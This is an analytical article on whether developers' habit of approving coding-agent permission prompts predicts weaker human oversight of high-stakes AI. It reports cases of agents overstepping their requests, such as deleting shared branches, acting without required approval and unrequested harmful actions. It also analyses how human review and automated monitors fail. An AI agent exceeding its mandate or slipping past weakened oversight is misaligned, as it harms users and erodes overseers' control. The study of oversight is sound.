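# Whether rubber-stamping of coding agent prompts predicts erosion of human oversight in high-stakes AI deployments

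## The inference from coding prompts to high-stakes decisions

Rubber-stamping means approving what an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes without examining it closely enough to find reasons to refuse. Much of the recent discussion concerns software developers, who nearly always say yes when AI coding agents ask permission before certain steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests from the company's own agent, and a later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Some writers take such behaviour as an early sign that human oversight will also fail where AI informs decisions on policing, medical care, welfare benefits or the use of force. Others reply that people act differently when a mistake could injure someone, cannot be undone, or could lead to the reviewer losing a licence.

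### Coding agents and permission prompts

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that does programming work on its user's computer. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, such as "fix the login bug", and the agent chooses and carries out the steps, which include reading and editing files, running commands and fetching material from the internet. Before some steps, the agent pauses and issues a permission prompt, which is a request to run a command, change a file or reach an outside resource. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how 18 interviewees and 115 survey respondents answer these prompts.

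A permission prompt typically shows the command and a few choices: "yes", "yes, and don't ask again", or "no". The command might be harmless, such as `npm test`, which runs a project's own tests, or destructive, such as `git push origin --delete old-login`, which deletes a branch (a separate line of work) from the server that the whole team shares. Anthropic describes a similar case from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

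The two commands look about equally dull, and some commands don't show even an expert what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Users can deal with these prompts in four ways, the most laborious of which is to answer every one. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 agent systems they compared include approval of individual operations. They note that one instruction to rework a login module can trigger dozens of prompts.

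Standing rules reduce the number of approval prompts. A user can let the agent run the tests or read files in one folder without asking each time. Many rules are much broader. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is nearly as broad.

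Users can also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This is less risky inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach.

The newest option hands the decision to a second AI model. Anthropic's version, auto mode, blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for its agent Codex. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that sessions with the reviewer stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions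 with manual approval. Users do not always know whether approval decisions are left to them or to a model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of five commercial agents, reports that Claude created an email draft without asking, although the setting read "Needs approval", because an automated reviewer had let it through.

Rubber-stamping is already becoming rarer in coding. Anthropic saw that its users approved nearly every request and stopped asking for their approval on most actions.

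### Related terms

A developer rubber-stamps a prompt by approving it without a check that could have led to a refusal. Clicking "yes" on the delete command above while reading email is rubber-stamping, but glancing at `npm test`, recognising it and clicking "yes" is not, even if the glance took half a second.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself, either by following its recommendation or by missing what it fails to flag. For example, a radiologist may overlook a shadow on a scan that they would otherwise have noticed, because the software marked nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes reviewers with this bias as no longer keeping an independent understanding of the task.

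Review is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. A benefits officer who has to sign 300 computer-generated decisions a day and cannot open the files behind them performs nominal review, however conscientious the officer may be. That failure comes from how the job is set up, but people can also rubber-stamp decisions when they have the time, information and authority to review them properly. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent as more autonomous than the firm's policy states if human approval is only a formality. It calls for evidence from firms that includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted as a test.

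A high-stakes deployment uses AI in decisions that can seriously harm people or institutions. For example, hospital software might rank emergency patients by urgency and have a nurse confirm the order. Erosion of oversight means that reviewers become less able or less ready to stop errors over time. If the nurse never had time to check the ranking, oversight has not eroded, because it was poor from the start.

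### The argument in four premises

Few of the people who make the inference spell it out. Put in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers approve most permission prompts without examining them.
2. They do so because of the conditions of the task (many requests, rare errors, opaque content, pressure to proceed), and not because the stakes are small.
3. The same conditions hold in high-stakes deployments.
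4. Greater stakes, irreversibility, liability and professional norms do not offset those conditions.

If all four are true, reviewers in high-stakes deployments will also approve most of what they see without examining it.

Several texts make at least part of this inference. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, starts from Anthropic's 93% figure and concludes that the human in the loop is "a formality that users power through to maintain their workflow". It applies this conclusion to AI agents across the industry but does not mention courts or hospitals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious, describing oversight of individual actions on agent platforms as "already showing strain". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the full inference, to "more consequential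 domains".

Premise 2 matters most, because it determines whether anything about coding should carry over. Some evidence supports it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster, and 20.6% of their survey respondents said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that stakes make no difference. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave similarly mixed accounts. They said they adjusted their oversight to the perceived stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One would not use AI output directly in high-priority work, while another became "more mindless" when rushing. These are self-reports, and people can sincerely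 believe they are being careful without making fewer errors. Still, sceptics can use them to argue that if developers give less attention to tasks where little is at risk, their carelessness over test commands is weak evidence of how a surgeon would oversee an AI.

Wang and colleagues agree that users turn into "OK-button machines", but they blame the design of current prompts and hold that human participation in security decisions is indispensable. If they are right, careless answers to badly designed prompts are poor evidence of how carefully people would act in a well-designed review.

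The conditions listed in premise 3 do not always occur together. A targeting officer may have seconds to decide but few decisions to make, while a benefits officer may have a long queue but no particular hurry over any one case. The reviewer's task also differs. Someone answering a permission prompt decides whether an action may go ahead, while someone reviewing a risk score decides whether to agree with a judgement about a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives a reason to expect similar behaviour across these settings. It describes "oversight saturation", in which agents work faster than people can review, repeated requests wear down scrutiny, and approval becomes reflexive. This should happen wherever agents generate the volume, but it may not happen where a doctor sees one recommendation per patient.

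Premise 4 contradicts most people's intuitions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) reflects the ordinary view, assigning approval-only oversight to tasks with many lower-stakes decisions, where mistakes carry no significant risk. Anthropic, too, still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that real customers depend on) themselves. That advice makes sense only if people can review more carefully when the stakes are high.

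*Designing Lethal Decisions*, a Modern War Institute essay by management professor Michael Santoro, argues that a last-minute human override is least reliable in combat, where people most want it. There is little time, the information is weak, and a strike is often irreversible. In lower-stakes settings, which for Santoro include even routine policing, human oversight can sometimes work as a backstop because errors are visible and officials can revisit a decision. On this view, high stakes tend to come with bad conditions for review, and premise 4 is, if anything, understated. Santoro argues from an imagined case, a white van that may carry explosives, and offers no measurements. The essay does not discuss coding agents.

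If all four premises hold, they imply that oversight is low, but it could have been low from the first day. Erosion also requires that people become more careless with exposure. There is some evidence that they do, since 33.6% of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study Anthropic published in early 2026, in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same study. Some of the apparent decline in oversight may therefore be a change of method, from approving each step to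 watching the work and stepping in.

### What "predicts" could mean

The claim that rubber-stamping coding prompts predicts weaker oversight elsewhere can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

People who draw this inference may mean that coding is one example of a general human tendency to stop checking requests when most are harmless, whether they come from a coding agent, a medical device or a web browser. Wang and colleagues draw the browser parallel, noting that users click through more than 90% of warnings about insecure connections without reading them. This tendency could exist even if habits formed in coding don't carry over to other work. To support the claim, researchers would have to put people under similar conditions in different kinds of work, at both high and low stakes, and compare detection rates (the share of harmful or wrong items that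 the reviewer stops). More data on coding would not help much, because coding is only one kind of work.

A stronger claim is that the habit itself spreads. A person who clicks "yes" all day on a coding agent might do the same with a legal or clinical tool. To test this, researchers would measure how carefully people review in one task, vary the same people's exposure to permission prompts in another, ideally at random, and then repeat the first measurement. A correlation between carelessness in the two tasks would not be enough, because a hurried or trusting person may be careless in both. The claim also covers a limited group of people, since presumably few police officers or caseworkers use coding agents.

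Coding may instead simply be early, with other fields adopting agents later and their reviewers then going through the same stages. The Decoder's headline about agents that thrive in software and barely exist elsewhere suggests this possibility. Supporting it would require records from several fields over a number of years, showing that scrutiny weakens as the volume of requests rises. Older findings of careless review in a high-stakes field would strengthen the case for a general tendency but weaken the case for coding as the forerunner, since the problem would have appeared in the other field first. A hospital might also skip the stage of constant prompts and start with automated checks, in which case the developers' experience would be a poor guide to how its staff would behave.

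### Gradual disempowerment

The question particularly interests writers on gradual disempowerment, the idea that humanity could lose control of its affairs without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Nobody has to intend this, because companies that keep strict human oversight would probably lose ground to companies that give it up, and states face similar pressure from their rivals.

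In their account, humans can keep formal control after losing real control. Politicians still make decisions, but AI systems advise them on what to legislate and even on what the law is. Oversight boards still meet, but the decisions they oversee become too complex for humans to review meaningfully, and any review that does happen may rely on more AI. In the terms used above, this is nominal review at the scale of a government. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

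Permission prompts are a small case of routine delegation that researchers can observe now, but they bear on only part of the theory. The four premises concern reviewers who stop paying attention, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push out attentive reviewers too, because paying attention takes time. Coding shows traces of that pressure. Anthropic says that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* attributed the use of AI tools to fear of falling behind others who use them.

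## What an approval rate does and does not show

The first premise is that developers approve most permission prompts without examining them. The evidence for it is mainly two approval rates that Anthropic reported for Claude Code, 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. Anthropic took the 97% rate to suggest that many users click through by reflex.

Both figures cover only the requests that reached a person. Claude Code reads and searches files without approval. In sessions with manual approval, it needs approval to run a command or change a file, unless the user has already allowed that kind of action. Neither post gives the period or the number of users behind its figure. The bigger problem, even with perfect records, is that an approval rate doesn't show how many requests were dangerous. Approving 97 of 100 requests would be alarming if ten of them were dangerous, but ordinary if only one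 request in a thousand was.

### The arithmetic of approval

A reviewer can refuse a harmful request or a harmless one. Refusals of harmful requests, as a share of all requests, equal the base rate times the detection rate. Refusals of harmless requests equal the remaining share times the false alarm rate. The reviewer approves everything else, so:

approval rate = 1 − [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

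The term "false alarm" is slightly misleading in coding, because developers refuse many safe commands for good reasons. They may want a different library, or the agent may have misunderstood the task.

Suppose 0.1% of commands are dangerous. A reviewer who stops every dangerous command and 2.9% of the safe ones would approve about 97% of all commands, and so would a reviewer who stops only 13.6% of the dangerous commands and 3% of the safe ones.

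| Per 100,000 prompts | Stops every dangerous command | Stops 13.6% of dangerous commands |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped (of 100) | 100 | about 14 |
| Safe commands stopped (of 99,900) | 2,897 | 2,997 |
| Commands approved | 97,003 | 96,989 |
| Approval rate | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The two reviewers differ by 14 approvals in 100,000, although one catches every dangerous command and the other approves six in seven of them. If the false alarm rate stays fixed, raising the detection rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by exactly the base rate of dangerous commands, which here is 0.1 percentage points. When harm is rare, an approval rate therefore mostly measures how often people refuse safe requests. The same caution applies to low override rates in policing and welfare.

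It also applies to the rise from 93% to 97%, which looks like growing carelessness. If 0.1% of commands are unsafe, even going from catching all of them to catching none would account for only 0.1 of those four points. The rest would have to come from users refusing fewer safe commands, perhaps because the agent had improved and gave them less reason to refuse, or because the mix of users and tasks had changed. There is some evidence that the agent improved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the company's hardest internal tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

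An approval rate of 97% would prove that review is poor only if dangerous requests were fairly common. Reviewers with that rate refuse 3% of requests, so if 10% of requests were dangerous, they could be stopping at most 30% of the dangerous ones. If 3% or fewer were dangerous, they could be stopping all of them.

Anthropic does not report what share of its prompts involve actions that should be refused, but two figures suggest that the share is low. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, 0.8% appeared irreversible, and its example is an email to a customer, which is usually harmless. Prompts probably cover riskier actions than that sample did. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 720 actions that needed approval, of which the automated reviewer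 refused 7, or about 1%.

OpenAI's reviewer also shows that a reviewer with a very high approval rate can still catch most harmful requests. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users, and refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The two percentages come from different sets of requests, and the synthetic cases may be easier than real ones.

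Two experiments with people also support this point, because participants in both approved about 73% of requests overall but caught different shares of the unsafe ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent handling email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 91.7% of the legitimate requests and caught 45% of the unsafe ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who ruled on every action approved 94.1% of the required actions and blocked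 59.6% of the others.

The overall approval rate works out to about 73% in both experiments. If participants kept the same detection and false alarm rates when only one request in a thousand was harmful, they would approve about 92% and 94% of requests, and Anthropic's March figure lies between the two. Those rates would probably change, since anyone who sees a harmful request every few minutes has a reason to watch for the next. But one would expect an approval rate of 93% whether reviewers catch about half of the harmful requests or none of them.

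The detection rates depend on what the researchers count as wrong. Thirty of Yan's 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The researchers counted the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, though many travellers would have welcomed it.

### The planted command

Researchers can measure a detection rate only if they know which requests are dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant one. Anthropic did this in an experiment published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed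 text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automated check stopped 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have achieved little, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. The other 110 got past both.

With so many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. A bigger problem is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Somebody who refuses 5% of prompts at random will stop 5% of the dangerous ones without reading anything. If the testers refused safe commands about as often as Claude Code's real users refuse commands in general (3% of the time), then the 13.6% reflects some attention, though not much. The check's 89% has the same problem, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%.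 In March, Anthropic reported that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

Testers also detected less as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. By then they were doing little better than if they had refused commands at random. This looks like habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence.

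However, each tester met only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts and may be more likely to meet the planted one late. This would matter little if the vendor chose the command's position at random, but the announcement does not state how the vendor chose. The fall also took place within single sessions. Testers who were down to 5% by the afternoon might have been back at 17% the next morning, in which case there would be no lasting erosion.

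The artificial setting probably made the testers look more careless than developers are at work. The files they put at risk were not their own, and they had reason to assume that the researchers would not let them do real damage. Security researchers have argued about this problem for years in studies of web browsers. Patrick's *Commentary on new usable security research* objected that one well-known experiment on bank websites overestimated how often people ignore security signs, because it neglected the psychology of taking part in a study. LERSSE, a computer security group at the University of British Columbia, repeated a laboratory study of browser warnings and found that what participants did in the laboratory differed sharply from what they said they would do in everyday life.

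People may describe their everyday habits too favorably, so records of actual use are better evidence. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) covers more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed users. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. The last figure is far below the 90% or more that Wang and colleagues cite for insecure-connection warnings. But permission prompts may well get less attention than browser warnings, because they can appear dozens of times a day and give no advice, whereas browser warnings are fairly unusual and advise the user to turn back.

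Knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful or less. If they read more carefully because they felt watched, 13.6% would be too high an estimate for ordinary use. But they thought they were in a coding study, so they may have hurried through the prompts to impress with their coding, which would make the estimate too low.

Planting only one command per session was realistic in that dangerous commands are rare in real work, but it gave the testers no chance to learn from a mistake. A developer who has lost a week's work to a bad command may read the next one properly, and the estimated catch rate is too low for developers who do. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, while real ones often look like a sensible next step in the task, which makes the estimate too high. With one observation per person, we can't tell whether about 14% of the testers were reliably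 careful or all of them were careful about 14% of the time. In the first case, an employer could improve the catch rate by choosing careful reviewers.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to justify making the automated check the default. Any resulting bias would lower the human figure and raise the check's. An outside vendor ran the sessions and recorded the answers, which is some protection. But the announcement does not list the planted commands, and if they resembled the actions Anthropic had designed the check to block, the check had an advantage. It is also unclear who the testers were, since Anthropic describes them as professional testers in the text but as developers in the chart caption. People with little command-line experience would recognise fewer dangerous commands, however attentive they were.

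These biases partly cancel, and the published numbers are not enough to calculate the net effect. But that effect would have to be very large to change the broad picture. Working developers would need to stop clearly dangerous commands at nearly four times the testers' rate just to stop half of them.

### Missing a danger without rubber-stamping

Low detection does not by itself establish premise 1, because a person can examine a prompt and still approve something harmful. Hossain and colleagues built their experiment around such cases. In one, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name is ordinary, but the agent copied raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier. Nobody could discover this from the prompt alone.

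When Hossain and colleagues gave other volunteers the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, approval of unsafe requests fell from 55.0% to 32.5%. Missing information therefore caused a good part of the failure. Volunteers with the conventional prompt typically took 16 seconds to decide, which is too long for a reflex. Those with the log took 39 seconds and found the work considerably more demanding.

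Something similar happens outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and traces 31 of them partly to prompts that did not show what the command would do. One of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something other than what they expected.

This excuse is weaker for Anthropic's testers, since the danger was in the text of the prompt. Inattention is the more likely explanation, perhaps together with a lack of expertise. But inattention is hard to reconcile with what developers report about themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. People who volunteer for a survey about permissions may be unusually conscientious, and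 they may also overrate their own care, as people often do.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in ordinary use, where developers' own code was at risk. It took Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, limited to users who had agreed to let it analyse their data, and had a model grade each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured the severity of harm, with 0 for something fully reversible such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The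 gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Serious unrequested harm still occurred under manual approval when real databases were at risk, which partly answers the objection that testers had nothing to lose. But the comparison doesn't give a detection rate, because it leaves out how many harmful actions people refused.

The gap is also hard to interpret because the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the share of sessions it flags in each mode. Suppose its systems flagged 1,000 out of every million manual sessions and 3,000 out of every million sessions with the check. Serious unintended harm would then turn up in 63 of the million manual sessions and 72 of the million with the check, reversing the ranking. These flagging rates are invented, but they are consistent with the published figures.

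Manual sessions may also involve riskier work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses the automated check for most things but turns it off for live infrastructure, where he verifies each action by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even when the reviewers are more careful. There is also a bias in the other direction, because Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the check on, so more may go wrong in a single session.

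A session that Anthropic counts as manual may involve little manual review. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had a standing rule allowing shell commands, nearly always a very broad one, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule written weeks earlier may therefore have allowed a harmful action in a manual session.

Rules that allow actions automatically also affect the approval rate, as does switching the prompts off. A developer who approves the project's tests a thousand times adds a thousand approvals to the count, but would add none by writing a rule to allow them, even though nobody would be examining the tests any more closely. The 97% approval rate therefore understates how much of an agent's work goes ahead without a human decision at the time.

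The standing rules are in one way better evidence for premise 1 than the approval rate, because we don't have to guess whether the user examined each command. A person who allows every Python command in advance cannot have examined the commands that later run under that rule. The habit also exists within OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one user always allowed a command that starts a second agent with its safeguards off. These users presumably know the risks better than most people.

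Still, switching off review can be a considered decision. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where an agent can do less harm. Anthropic's figures do not show how many of the broad rules belong to people working in such environments. The figures are consistent with the growing trust seen in Anthropic's earlier study, in which users who had completed 750 sessions approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions.

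In Yan's experiment, people who got fewer prompts did not seem to review the remaining ones more carefully. Another 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They then received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among participants who answered every prompt. The comparison is not exact, because these 35 participants saw overreaching actions only where they had chosen "ask". They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they put off most of the decisions they could have settled in advance, and they usually said yes when asked later.

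Developers also oversee agents outside permission prompts, and there they object often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns (a turn is one user message and the work that follows), and they interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

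Most of this resistance, though, seems to concern the quality of the work. In Anthropic's analysis of why users interrupt, they most often did so to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Much of the resistance also comes after the agent has acted. A developer can usually restore a badly edited file from an earlier version, but objecting afterward can't make a password secret again once the agent has posted it on a public site.

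## Whether developers look harder at riskier requests

The second premise holds that developers approve carelessly because of their working conditions, rather than because little is at stake. A sceptic could reply that most permission prompts concern commands that could do hardly any damage, so developers sensibly save time by not reading each one closely. The premise requires something closer to habituation, in which repetition has dulled developers' attention to every prompt, including those for risky commands.

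Both accounts fit a developer who approves `npm test` for the hundredth time without reading it, but they predict different responses if the next command could wipe a customer database. A developer who was saving effort on low-risk requests would probably read that command, while one whose attention has dulled would probably approve it unread.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a request pays only if:

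base rate × detection rate × loss > cost of checking

The left side is the average saving from one check. Suppose 0.1% of requests are harmful and a developer who reads carefully stops 80% of those. Suppose also that reading a request takes 18 seconds, which costs $0.50 for someone who earns $100 an hour. If a harmful request would do $100 of damage, the check saves 0.001 × 0.8 × $100 = $0.08, so skipping it is sensible. If the damage would be $10,000, the check saves $8 and is well worth making. The check breaks even when the damage would be $625.

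The rule leaves out the cost of refusing harmless requests, and it takes the detection rate as given. Someone who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would break even on checking when the potential loss was about $3,700, so people who are bad at spotting danger have less reason to look for it.

A decline in care over time fits both accounts. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful, and one interviewee explained, "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". That could be habituation, or the developer could have learned that the agent rarely asks for anything harmful and now see less point in checking. To tell the accounts apart, we need to know whether developers check riskier requests more carefully.

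### Plans and single prompts

The largest difference in scrutiny on record is between permission prompts and plans. Claude Code can write a plan and wait for approval before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic presents as a sign that they scrutinise other dialogues more closely than permission prompts. This seems to fit the idea that users save their attention for decisions where mistakes matter more, since a bad plan can waste hours and a bad command usually wastes seconds.

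However, users may reject a plan because they want something else. A version of Claude Code's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists three ways to approve a plan and one alternative, "Keep planning", which sends the user's feedback to the agent for another round of planning. Someone who likes the plan but wants a different database has to choose "Keep planning", and Anthropic presumably counts that as a rejection. Plans also tend to come up when disagreement is likely. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for a similar feature, recommends planning for unclear requirements and ambiguous architecture, and advises against it for obvious bug fixes.

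The 39% rejection rate for plans looks like ordinary disagreement about the work, since developers push back on agents about that often in general. Baumann and colleagues measured a pushback rate of roughly 46%, and it was about the same even in sessions where the agent wrote all the code.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that safety is a secondary reason for stepping in. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Only 34% said they step in because the agent is about to run a risky or destructive command, which may be partly because agents seldom try to run one. But 65% said an agent should pause and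 check with them when changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Developers could give plans more attention than permission prompts even if the stakes were the same, because reading plans saves them more on average. Suppose four in ten plans are wrong, reading catches 80% of the errors, and following a wrong plan wastes half an hour of a $100-an-hour developer's time. Reading a plan then saves $16 on average (0.4 × 0.8 × $50). If only one permission prompt in a thousand is harmful, the possible loss would have to be $20,000 for a prompt to be equally worth reading. Users may therefore read plans because plans are often wrong, which is no evidence that they would read a rare but very dangerous command.

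The gap also depends on what is counted. One plan can cover a whole task, while the task may involve dozens of prompts. If a user has a 3% chance of refusing each prompt, independent of the others, the chance of at least one refusal in 16 prompts is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users might therefore refuse at least one prompt during a task about as often as they reject a plan, although refusals in real sessions probably cluster, which would lower the 39% figure.

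The plan figure shows that prompts have not made users indifferent to everything an agent shows them. But users who approve prompts out of habit might still read plans, because plans are rarer and each one is different.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced Claude Code users turn off approval prompts more often, but they also interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

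If these users have moved from approving each step to watching the work, they now focus on problems they notice instead of routine steps. But The Decoder wrote that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The rates of automatic approval and interruption are separate averages, so they don't show whether the people who switched off the prompts are the ones who interrupt.

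Even close watching protects less against mistakes that happen quickly. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong module can stop it after a minute and lose little, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone can react. In Anthropic's data, the five most common reasons for interrupting an agent do not include preventing a dangerous action.

Anthropic also found a pattern that seems to count against economising. Across its customers' agents, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks carry more risk, people are less involved where more could go wrong. But approving every step takes more effort as the number of steps grows, so a developer who faces 500 steps may check a smaller share of them even if more is at stake.

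### Requests that look risky

Developers say they check riskier requests more carefully. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they did so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so for unexpected requests. Another 56.1% said they would never grant an agent administrator access. One interviewee recalled an agent that asked to delete the entire C drive. The interviewee asks agents to justify deletions and prefers to make any warranted ones by hand.

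These answers support economising, but they don't show how much more carefully people check riskier requests. A developer who spends half a second on read requests and a full second on deletions could truthfully say they check deletions more carefully. Respondents also chose from statements the researchers had drawn from their interviews, and few people would want to deny being careful about deletions.

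Wu and colleagues also asked how often respondents approve each of seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for reaching the internet or other outside tools (36%). Destructive or privileged commands fell within that range, so at least a fifth of respondents said they often approve them without close review. The ordering gives some support to the idea that developers economise on review by looking harder at riskier requests, but the range is narrow for actions that differ so much in what they can destroy or expose. As Wu and colleagues point out, approving without close review can also be reasonable when an action is familiar.

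Yan's experiment recorded decisions instead of asking people about their habits, though the participants were not developers. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient and any amount of money. Among people who decided on every action, nearly all approved the unrequested call to the airport, but only 35% approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, 35% let the assistant read bank transactions, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They evidently distinguished harmless extras from intrusive ones. However, their approvals matched the stakes only loosely, since they approved $12 of travel insurance as often as the permanent deletion.

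Another result from the experiment seems to support the dulled-attention explanation. For the 35 participants who set standing rules first, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of these, and the other 15 ran automatically under a rule. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since someone who approves travel insurance may want it.

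In 56 cases in the study by Salerno and colleagues, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, and then received a prompt about that same action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Repetition is unlikely to be the cause, because this group saw fewer prompts than the participants who decided on every action, and spent about nine seconds on each. Perhaps an action that sounds unacceptable in the abstract looks reasonable in the middle of a trip. Developers may therefore be more permissive when a request arrives than they said they would be.

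### Dangers that the prompt does not show

Developers can look harder at a dangerous request only if they notice that it is dangerous. Many have learned to look for the word "delete". Other dangerous requests, like the earlier `python3 setup.py` example, contain no such cue, so a developer who reads every deletion carefully will still let them through.

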